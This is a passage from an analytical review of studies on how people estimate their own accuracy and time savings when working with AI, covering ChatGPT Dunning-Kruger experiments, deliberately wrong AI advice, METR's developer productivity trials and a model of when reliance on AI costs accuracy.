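The first experiment had no control group of its own. In the second, Fernandes and colleagues analysed data from 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who worked alone. Both groups could expect the bonus for accurate estimates, but everyone received the full £0.50. The test took 52 minutes on average with ChatGPT and 25 minutes without it.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
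|---|---|---|
| Average score (standard deviation) | 13.31 (2.44) | 9.71 (3.59) |
| Average estimate after the test (standard deviation) | 17.13 (3.16) | 13.62 (4.14) |
| Average signed error | +3.82 | +3.91 |

People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores, but no more than people who worked alone. The two errors differed by 0.09 of a question. The reported standard deviations and correlations imply a 95% interval of about −0.9 to +0.7 questions for the effect of AI on the error. The data are therefore compatible with a small effect in either direction, but not with AI adding a whole question to people's overestimation.

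The group with ChatGPT scored 3.6 questions higher than the group without it, and its estimates were 3.5 questions higher. On average, AI therefore raised people's estimates by about as much as it raised their scores. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions.

The second experiment casts doubt on the first experiment's suggestion that AI made overestimation much worse. In the first, ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by 3.5 questions, compared with 1.4 among Jansen and colleagues' participants. The people without AI in the second experiment scored about the same as Jansen and colleagues' participants but gave estimates 2.8 questions higher. Neither of these groups used AI, so the difference may come from how the researchers recruited people, what else they asked them or the bonus they offered. The bonus is unlikely to explain all of it, because ChatGPT users'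 estimates were only 0.6 questions higher in the second experiment than in the first.

The control group in the second experiment worked under most of the same conditions as the ChatGPT users, so it is the better comparison. But the researchers excluded many more people from it, which may have changed its average error.

AI users can still look worse at judging their own accuracy when researchers compare people with equal scores. Without AI, estimates rose by about 0.29 for each additional correct answer. An unaided person who got 13.3 right would be expected to estimate about 14.7, or 1.4 too high, while the average ChatGPT user, with the same score, estimated 17.1. This compares unusually strong unaided performers with ordinary ChatGPT users, so it does not show that AI makes people worse judges of their accuracy. But if two people both score 13, the one who used ChatGPT will probably give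 the higher estimate.

The promised bonus did not make ChatGPT users' estimates of their own performance more accurate. Their error was +3.8 with the bonus and +3.5 in the first experiment, which had no bonus. This makes it less likely that they overestimated merely because they did not care, but the chance to earn £0.50 is a weak incentive.

### Confidence in single answers

Confidence ratings were higher with ChatGPT, but they separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups.

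| | First experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in correct answers | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Average area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| People above 0.5 | 85% | 80% | 83% |

Fernandes and colleagues describe the ChatGPT users' sensitivity as very low and see it as evidence that people monitor themselves poorly when they use AI. But sensitivity was just as low without AI, so ChatGPT does not seem to have lowered it.

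This measure could still hide a difference, because ChatGPT users scored much higher and Fernandes and colleagues did not calculate metacognitive efficiency, which would have adjusted for that. The judgments also differ between conditions, because people without AI judge their own reasoning, while many of those with AI judge whether ChatGPT was right.

People's estimates of their total scores were more closely related to their average confidence than to their actual scores. Average confidence and estimated score correlated at 0.46 in the first experiment, and at 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.60 without it in the second. The correlations between actual and estimated scores were 0.32, 0.34 and 0.25, respectively. The dot-comparison tasks gave a similar result.

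If the confidence slider is read as a percentage, ChatGPT users in the second experiment had an average confidence of about 85%, which implies 17.0 correct answers, close to their estimate of 17.1. People without AI averaged about 75%, which implies 15.0, but estimated only 13.6. The usual gap between confidence in single answers and estimates of the total therefore appears only in the group without AI. This difference may deserve its own study, but the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain" rather than showing probabilities, so the conversion may be misleading.

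### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern vanish?

In the ordinary sense of the term, the Dunning-Kruger effect persisted when people used AI, although Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI eliminated it. Among ChatGPT users in the first experiment, the lowest scorers overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions and the highest scorers by 1.7, a difference that was statistically significant in the researchers' own test (p = 0.006). In the second experiment, the lowest scorers again overestimated more than the highest. The standardised difference was 0.73 with ChatGPT and 1.42 without it, so the pattern was weaker with AI but still clear.

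ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike, which by itself weakens the pattern.

| | First experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, with ChatGPT | Second experiment, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.88 | 2.44 | 3.59 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 3.72 | 3.16 | 4.14 |
| Correlation of estimate and score | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of error and score | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.54 |
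| Slope of estimate on score | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The correlations between error and score add no information, because they can be calculated from the three rows above them. The formula that gave −0.43 also gives both values from the second experiment. For the ChatGPT users in that experiment, the error has a standard deviation of 3.27, so the correlation is (0.34 × 3.16 − 2.44) / 3.27 = −0.42.

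The slope is more informative. In the second experiment, estimates rose by 0.44 per correct answer with ChatGPT and by 0.29 without it. If AI had removed the pattern, the slope with ChatGPT would be close to 1. The reported figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.06 to +0.37 for the difference between the two slopes, so the slope with ChatGPT is not reliably higher than the slope without it.

The claim that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared is based on the model of bias (b) and noise (σ), in which Fernandes and colleagues require σ to be above 1 for the effect to be present. The brackets show 95% intervals.

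| Group | Bias b | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.60) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Jansen and colleagues' sample, without AI | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) | 1.78 (1.69 to 1.88) |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.85) | 1.13 (0.93 to 1.36) |
| Second experiment, without AI | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.95) | 1.53 (1.18 to 1.96) |

In the first experiment, bias was about twice as large with AI as in the older sample. In the second, bias was slightly smaller with AI than without, and the probability that AI increased bias was only 18% under the model. This matches the simple comparison of average errors.

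The noise parameter σ was close to 1 with ChatGPT in both experiments and higher without it. But in the second experiment, the interval for ChatGPT users reaches 1.36, so the data do not rule out a moderate Dunning-Kruger effect even by the researchers' strict definition. The two groups' values also lead to similar predictions. At a true accuracy of 30%, the model predicts a perceived accuracy of 54% with ChatGPT and 56% without it. At 80%, it predicts 90% with ChatGPT and 85% without it.

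There is also reason to doubt that σ was as low as 1. The model assumes that each person has the same chance of getting each question right, and that luck makes their score vary accordingly. If all 246 ChatGPT users in the first experiment had a 65% chance on each question, about 11 of them should have scored 17 or higher by luck alone, but none did. A likely reason is that ChatGPT kept getting the same few questions wrong, so people who copied its answers got similar scores.

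The model therefore probably attributes too much of the variation between ChatGPT users to luck and too little to real differences in performance. If the real differences were larger, people's estimates would have captured a smaller share of them, and σ would have been above 1. Researchers could test this by refitting the model with a separate difficulty for each question.

Fernandes and colleagues mention a less dramatic interpretation, that AI may have made people similar in skill without making any of them more aware of how well they did.

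### AI literacy

Participants who used ChatGPT also completed a 31-item questionnaire measuring their technical understanding of AI and their ability to appraise it critically and apply it in practice. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

These correlations are small. Technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences in people's errors. Someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation higher would, on average, overestimate by 0.8 of a question more in the first experiment and 0.7 more in the second. For critical appraisal, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.14, and only the second was reliable. For practical application, they were 0.05 and 0.09, and neither was reliable.

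People with more technical understanding gave higher estimates of their own accuracy (correlations of 0.17 and 0.18 in the two experiments) but did not score higher (−0.06 and −0.04). Their confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers less well in the second experiment (−0.21), but there was no reliable relationship in the first.

Participants rated their own knowledge, so some may simply have given themselves high ratings on everything, including their test scores. If self-rated technical knowledge also predicted overestimation among people who took the test without AI, the cause would have little to do with using AI. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to their control group, so we cannot tell from their data whether this is true.

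### How others reported the results

In the second experiment's most important comparison, people without AI overestimated their performance slightly more than AI users did. Fernandes and colleagues mention this in their results, but their abstract and conclusion discuss only how much AI users overestimated. Aalto University's press statement of October 2025, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, does not mention the control group's error either. Its title suggests that AI causes the overestimation, which the second experiment does not support.

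Later accounts repeat the omission. The gap between actual and self-assessed performance widened in the first experiment, compared with the older sample, but not in the second. Koch cites both experiments but writes that the gap widens with AI, and builds a theory on the idea that AI separates how well people do from how well they think they do.

News reports described the Dunning-Kruger result in incompatible ways. Landymore (2025), in *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, first writes that AI seems to make the effect "even worse" and then quotes Robin Welsch, who co-wrote the study, saying that it vanishes. Neuroscience News presents the effect as reversed in its headline, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. That idea comes from the university's statement, which uses "reversal" for the link between AI literacy and overestimation.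 But that link involves people's self-reported knowledge of AI, not their test scores. Dolan gives a fuller account and describes the control group, but reports that low and high scorers with AI overestimated by similar amounts, when in the first experiment the difference was almost three questions.

Live Science's headline, *The more that people use AI, the more likely they are to ...*, links overestimation to AI use, but the experiments measured how much people said they knew about AI, not how often they used it.

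Aalto University also reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. Yet in the first experiment, 246 people sent 11,944 messages for 4,920 answers, an average of 2.4 per question. A few people sending very many messages could explain the difference. Some people may also have pasted a question and its answer options separately, since almost three quarters of the messages were largely copied from the test.

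### What the same estimate would mean with a better AI

GPT-4o got 68% of these questions right, but newer models do far better. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models on 50 logical reasoning questions from the April 2025 LSAT, which appeared after the developers had collected the models' training data, and on 633 older ones. Five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, got between 94% and 100% right on the new questions and about 98% to 99% on the old ones. These models date from 2025, and the best models at the end of 2026 are even stronger.

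Suppose someone copies every answer from an AI and estimates that she got 17 of 20 right. She is overconfident only if the AI got fewer than 17 right.

| AI | Accuracy on logical reasoning | Expected score out of 20 | Error of an estimate of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models in Ku's study | 46% to 57% | 9 to 11 | +6 to +8 |
| GPT-4o in the ChatGPT experiments | 68% | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning step turned off | 88% to 94% | 17.6 to 18.8 | −0.6 to −1.8 |
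| Five leading models with reasoning | 94% to 100% | 18.8 to 20 | −1.8 to −3 |

Ku did not use the 20 questions from the ChatGPT experiments, so the table gives only a rough idea of how newer models would do on them. But the differences are large enough to turn an overestimate into an underestimate. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, someone who copies all its answers would get 19.6 right on average, so an estimate of 17 would be 2.6 too low.

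An estimate of 17 could still be accurate if she often overruled the AI. People without AI got about 49% of the questions right. At that accuracy, she would have to replace the AI's answers with her own on about a quarter of the questions, chosen at random, to lower her expected score from 19.6 to 17. In the ChatGPT experiments, people on average scored only 0.3 to 0.7 of a question lower than the AI alone. If that gap stayed the same, they would score about 19 with the better model.

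People might also raise their estimates if they used a better AI or had heard how good it was. But an average score of 19 out of 20 leaves room for an average overestimate of at most 1 point. A small error, or even underestimation, in a new experiment would therefore not show that people had become better at judging themselves. Nearly everyone would also score almost the same, so 20 questions of this kind could hardly show whether people can tell a good performance from a poor one.

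The similarity between the errors with and without AI in the second experiment is therefore also specific to GPT-4o. If ChatGPT had been nearly perfect and the people using it had still estimated 17.1 correct answers, they would have underestimated their score by about two questions, while the control group overestimated its score by almost four.

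## Estimates in other tasks done with AI

People could underestimate their scores with a nearly perfect AI, even if they copied every answer, and would probably overestimate them with an AI that is nearly always wrong. One team has set up experiments of this kind. Other researchers have asked people how much time an AI saves them, or have taken the AI away and tested people alone. Most of these studies did not ask for a global estimate of accuracy, so their evidence is less direct than the ChatGPT experiments.

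### When the advice is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the language model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to answer.

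In the first experiment, people could send each question to the model. About 10% of requests failed, so the researchers used saved wrong replies in the later experiments. People saw these on request, except in the last experiment, where the replies appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

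| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 (812), no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843), no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
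| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people answered nearly every question but got far fewer right than without it. The advice almost certainly led some of them to give up answers they would have got right alone.

An "I don't know" shows that someone's confidence was too low to commit to an answer, but not how low. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100 after each question. These ratings are local confidence, and participants did not estimate how many of their six answers were right. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If the ratings are read as percentages, people without AI were about right on average (28% correct), while people with AI were too confident by 66 percentage points, since their ratings imply 4.6 correct answers out of six and they averaged 0.6.

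A global estimate might have been lower, but even if it had been 19 points lower, the largest gap Gigerenzer and colleagues found, the overestimate here would still have been more than 45 points.

Financial incentives helped a little. Under the payment rule, answering paid off only for someone with more than a 50% chance of being right. In experiment 2, people with AI were wrong on about 81% of the questions, so they lost an average of 38 cents over the six. They would have lost nothing by always writing "I don't know". People without AI also answered too often, but lost only about 8 cents.

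People with money at stake asked for advice less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3). Their accuracy with AI was five to seven points higher in all three experiments, but without AI it was higher only in experiment 2. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this. Money did not reliably change how often people gave these answers in experiment 2. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, it made them more common both with and without AI. The sums were small, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when much more is at stake.

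### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice so that people could not gain accuracy by following it. If the advice had been mostly right, a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been hard to interpret, because following an accurate AI is sensible.

They may still have had sensible reasons to follow it. Someone who has found chatbots right about three-quarters of the time could reasonably report a confidence of 76 after copying an answer. Her mistake would be to assume that film details are like the questions she usually asks.

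The 66 points therefore don't measure how overconfident people are in ordinary use. The researchers also tried some of the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest, about a vehicle in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others. If an AI got five of the six questions right, and people copied all its answers and felt just as sure as the participants did, they would be right 83% of the time and slightly underconfident.

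The experiments also had no condition with correct advice, so they cannot test sensitivity, meaning whether people feel less sure when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Marcoccia and colleagues mention related experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. In those experiments, people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident.

Studies of clinicians are closer to ordinary use, because most of the advice is right. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from images, first without advice and then with an invented AI diagnosis. The AI diagnosis was correct for 18 images and wrong for three, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% when it was shown. People did worse on the three images with wrong advice than on the others. They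 had already done worse on those three without advice, but the gap widened when they saw the AI diagnoses. Without the first round, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of the AI. The researchers compared average confidence for the two sets of images, which is again local confidence.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with advice from a language model. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time. Finding out whether they noticed that they had changed right answers to wrong ones would require asking them what score they expected.

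### When the benefit is speed

Many people use AI to save time rather than to get more answers right. Researchers can score estimates of the time saved in the same way, by subtracting the measured saving from the estimated saving. A positive error means that people overestimated the time saved.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One group of 600 predicted how long each task would take alone and with a chatbot. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

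| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time quite well. Almost all of the 48-second error came from predicting their time with AI. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole task to take. On the easier version of each task, the AI slowed people down by ten seconds. The overall saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically reliable.

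People overestimated how much mental effort AI would save them. They expected it to save 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but it saved 0.62. They accurately predicted the effort of doing a task with AI (1.76, against 1.74 reported afterwards) but overestimated the effort of doing it alone (2.66, against 2.36).

The predictions were prospective and concerned the time and effort of single tasks, so they were neither global estimates of accuracy nor local confidence. The groups were mostly different people, with 307 taking part in both, and the results show an average error but not whether people who expected large savings got them. The design may also have made the AI look slow, because everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even for a sum they could do in their heads. People predicting their time "with AI" may not have imagined that.

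Yu and colleagues also report that people underestimate how much they use AI. In a separate experiment with 498 people, participants used the chatbot on 47% of tasks, while a prediction group said they would use it on 33%. On easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. But the prediction question asked how people would *prefer* to do the task, which can differ from what they do even if they judge their own behaviour correctly, especially when the chatbot is right below the answer box. A single prompt also counted as use, even if the person only wanted to check an answer. Participants were not asked afterwards how often they had used the AI, so the experiment does not show that they were unaware of how much they used it.

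A third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether practice corrects the belief. The researchers assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. These agreement ratings have no correct value to compare them with, so they are weaker evidence that the error grows than the table's figures in seconds are that it exists.

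### Professional programmers

The clearest comparison of professionals' estimates with their results comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI could be used on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. After the trial, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time overall.

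The developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The forecasts were too optimistic by 43 percentage points and the recollections by 39. The recollection resembles a retrospective global estimate, except that it concerns time. The forecast averages estimates for single tasks, so the small difference between 24% and 20% does not measure how much the developers learned.

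The developers' forecasts still tracked which tasks would take longer. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, even though the developers were wrong about how AI would affect their times. Estimates of test scores can likewise be wrong on average and still track differences in actual scores.

The experienced developers failed to notice a slowdown of nearly a fifth, but they had few tasks to judge from. Each completed only about 15, roughly half of them with AI, and never did the same task both ways. If the standard deviation of task times is as large as their mean, a comparison of eight tasks with seven has a standard error of about 50%, so even a developer who remembered every task perfectly could not have detected the effect.

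With so little to go on, people are likely to fall back on what they expected. In the weighted average that Moore and Healy use for quiz scores, the developers would recall 20% if they gave a weight of about 0.9 to their expectation (24%) and about 0.1 to an accurate impression (−19%). If their impressions were inaccurate, the weights would be different. The developers reported the time for each task themselves, so they seem to have known how long single tasks took without drawing the right conclusion about AI.

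In an older trial, by contrast, programmers underestimated how much AI helped them. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 trial in which freelance programmers were hired to write a simple web server, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a saving of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%). The Copilot users estimated their gain at only 35%.

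| Study | What people judged | Estimated saving | Measured saving | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Single tasks, before | 56% | 8% | +48 |
| Becker and colleagues | Single tasks, before | 24% | −19% | +43 |
| Becker and colleagues | AI's overall effect, after | 20% | −19% | +39 |
| Peng and colleagues | The one task, after | 35% | 56% | −21 |

The last row depends on what the programmers meant by 35%. The question was about productivity, and someone who works 35% faster saves only 26% of the time. If they meant that they worked 35% faster, they underestimated the benefit even more.

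The programmers without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration and guessed how much it would have helped them, and their guesses also averaged 35%. People apparently learned little about how much time the tool had saved them from using it for an hour or so, perhaps because they had no second attempt to compare with. Estimates after using AI were fairly similar in the two trials (20% and 35%), although the real effects were far apart. People overestimated the benefit where AI did not help and underestimated it where AI helped a lot, much as they misjudge their scores on unexpectedly hard and easy quizzes. Two trials with different tools, tasks and programmers are not enough to establish this pattern, but it fits both trials better than a general tendency to overrate AI does.

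### What METR found later

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February report, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, but the slowdown found in early 2025 no longer seems to describe AI's effect on these developers well.

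If the ten returning developers had again recalled a saving of 20%, their error would have been about +2 points instead of +39, even though they would have been no better at judging themselves. The error of +39 therefore depended as much on the tools of early 2025 as on the people who used them.

METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

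*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed these data. Tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up a lot went 12% faster with it, compared with 6% across all tasks. This suggests that the developers could partly tell where AI would help. But the difference is only six percentage points, and METR's confidence intervals are at least 24 points wide.

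Surveys produce much larger estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, and the median answer was that they worked three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a nice-looking dashboard. Nobody measured the respondents' work, so it is unknown whether their estimates were too high or too low. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial and corrected, or overcorrected, their estimates.

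METR knows of only one study, its own trial from early 2025, that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, finds that results are more often positive when researchers ask developers about their productivity than when they measure it, but the two sets of results come from different studies.

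METR (2026) also estimated speedups without a comparison group. It had a language model read records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. The speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Several staff members estimated their own speedups for a few days of work, and all their estimates were below the model's. The model's figures are probably too high and are meant as a rough upper limit, so the staff did not necessarily underestimate their gains.

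In the most recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone did the same programming task with either a newer or an older model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to achieve what those with the older one had achieved in eight. Since nobody worked without AI, the pilot did not measure how much time AI saves compared with working unaided. As fewer people are willing to work without AI, researchers will find it harder to get the unaided results they need to check people's estimates of how much time AI saves.

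### Why time is not accuracy

Whether people estimate their speed or their accuracy, they have to judge a result that they and the AI produced together. An answer that comes easily can make them feel both faster and more accurate than they were.

But time saved is the difference between how long a task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it, whereas a global estimate of aided accuracy concerns only answers that were actually given and can be marked. The closest match to an estimate of time saved is therefore an estimate of how many *more* questions someone got right because of the AI. The error in that estimate can differ a good deal from the error in the estimate of the aided score, as it did in the first ChatGPT experiment.

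AI can also make people more accurate but slower. In the second ChatGPT experiment, people with ChatGPT scored higher than people without it but took about twice as long. Someone using ChatGPT could have known that it was slowing her down and still have overestimated her score.

The studies of speed also keep the quality of the work roughly constant, because otherwise a fast, careless answer would count as time saved. Yu and colleagues removed wrong and poor answers, Peng and colleagues stopped timing only when the program passed all 12 tests, and the developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues worked on projects with strict reviews. This makes the times comparable, but accuracy hardly varies, so none of the three studies can show whether people who overestimate the time they save also overestimate how often they are right.

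### When the AI is taken away

People who have worked with an AI may mistake its knowledge for their own and overestimate how well they will do without it. Psychologists first raised this concern about search engines. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who search the internet overrate how well they can explain things. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reported that people who had answered general-knowledge questions with Google expected to do better on a later test without the internet than people who had relied on memory. Ward's participants predicted their unaided performance, which is much closer to an estimate made before a task than the ratings of knowledge that Fisher and colleagues collected.

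In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) had 105 students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer questions on them. One group could always use a chatbot, one never could, and a third could use it only when a program unlocked it. The program had been trained on simulated students and had learned to favour giving access after some failed attempts. After a drawing game meant to clear their short-term memory, all the students answered nine new questions without AI, eight of which counted, and said whether they thought each answer was right.

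These are local, yes-or-no judgements. Their sum is the number of answers each student believed to be right, which can stand in for a retrospective estimate. But the researchers did not ask students for a total, and students might have given a different number.

| Average per student | AI always available | AI at chosen times | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Answers judged right | 5.31 | 6.03 | 6.59 |
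| Signed error | +1.28 | +0.92 | +1.34 |
| Judgements that were correct | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Share of right answers judged right | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Share of wrong answers judged wrong | 48% | 49% | 36% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the others. Let *b* be the number of wrong answers that a student judged to be right, and *c* the number of right answers that the student judged to be wrong. Then *b* + *c* is 8 minus the number of correct judgements, and *b* − *c* is the signed error. For the group that always had AI, the sum averages 2.83 and the difference 1.28, so *b* averages about 2.06 and *c* about 0.78.

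Students who had always had the chatbot scored 1.2 questions lower than those who had never had it, and judged 1.3 fewer of their answers to be right. They overestimated their scores, but no more than the students without AI did, so there is no sign here that they mistook the chatbot's knowledge for their own. The sample is small, though, and the 95% interval for the difference in overestimation between the groups runs from about −0.8 to +0.7 questions.

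Rotter and colleagues emphasise instead that the group with timed access made more correct judgements about their own answers than the group that always had AI (5.95 against 5.17, p = 0.023), which they interpret as better metacognitive accuracy. However, this measure rises with the score. Even a student with no insight who declares all her answers right makes one correct judgement for every right answer. The group with timed access got 1.1 more answers right, which could account for the 0.8 additional correct judgements. The two groups recognised about the same share of their wrong answers, 49% and 48%.

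Some features of the experiment make even these comparisons uncertain. All students in a session were in the same condition, and there were only nine sessions, so differences between groups may partly be differences between sessions. The researchers excluded students who got every question wrong, who have the most room to overestimate. In the group with timed access, 43% never used the chatbot, either because the program kept it locked or because they chose not to.

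The result may also be consistent with Ward's. His participants predicted their scores before they saw the test, when the memory of having found every answer could still mislead them, whereas the students judged answers they had just struggled with. An AI could make people predict higher scores but have little effect on their estimates after they have tried alone. However, the 704 learners in *Designing Against Deskilling* predicted slightly lower scores than they got. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask the same students to estimate their total score before and after an unaided test.

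## What the gaps say about trust and reliance

Someone can badly misjudge her score and still use an AI well. When her answer differs from the AI's, her final score depends only on which answer she picks. If she doesn't know which questions she or the AI is likely to get wrong, she does best by always following whichever is more accurate overall. Wrong beliefs lower her score only if they make her follow the less accurate one.

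### When a wrong belief costs something

Suppose Anna and Ben would each get 50% of the questions right alone, and the AI gets 68% right, as GPT-4o did on the law school questions. Each submits either their own answers or the AI's, whichever they believe are more accurate.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed own accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Believed AI accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| Whose answers they submit | Her own | The AI's |
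| Result if the AI is right 68% of the time | 50% (18 points lost) | 68% (nothing lost) |
| Result if the AI is right 40% of the time | 50% (nothing lost) | 40% (10 points lost) |

Anna is nearly right about the AI, but she overrates herself so much that she ignores it and loses 18 points. Ben misjudges both himself and the AI but loses nothing by following it, because it is more accurate than he is. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 40% and their beliefs stayed the same, Ben would lose 10 points by following it, while Anna would avoid a loss because her overconfidence would still lead her to ignore it.

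Anna and Ben both overrate themselves and both overrate the AI, so the direction of the errors does not show who will lose. When the AI is the more accurate source, a person wrongly keeps her own answers if

error about oneself − error about the AI > AI's accuracy − own accuracy

For Anna, the left side is 25 − 2 = 23 points, which is more than the real difference of 18. For Ben, it is 10 − 17 = −7. A better AI makes this mistake harder to make but increases the loss when it happens. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, Anna would have to overrate herself by 48 points more than she overrates the AI, and she would then lose 48 points.

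Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, set out a similar rule formally. They assume people know their own accuracy, so only a wrong belief about the AI can mislead them. They tested the rule with 545 people, who read transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group, and about half of the participants learned this number before they chose.

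With the weakest AI, people who did not know its accuracy ended with fewer right answers than they started with, much like Ben with the 40% AI. Telling people the accuracy prevented this loss. The best AI improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the excessive reliance on the weaker AIs to people's expectations, which the researchers measured by asking them how many of the AI's five guesses were right. But the groups also read different transcripts, and people working alone did worse than chance on those paired with the weakest AI.

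### Knowing which answers to doubt

Anna can reach at most 68% by always following the better source. To score higher than either she or the AI would alone, she has to keep her own answers on the questions where she is more likely than the AI to be right.

Even a perfect estimate of overall unaided accuracy cannot show whether a person can score higher than the AI by choosing when to follow it. Suppose someone feels sure of half her answers and gets 80% of those right, but only 20% of the others, so her overall accuracy is 50%. If the AI is right on 68% of both kinds of question, she can keep the answers she feels sure of and follow the AI on the rest, which gives her 74% (half of 80% plus half of 68%). If she were instead equally likely to be right on every question, keeping any of her own answers would lower her score below the AI's 68%. An estimate of 50% would be correct in both cases.

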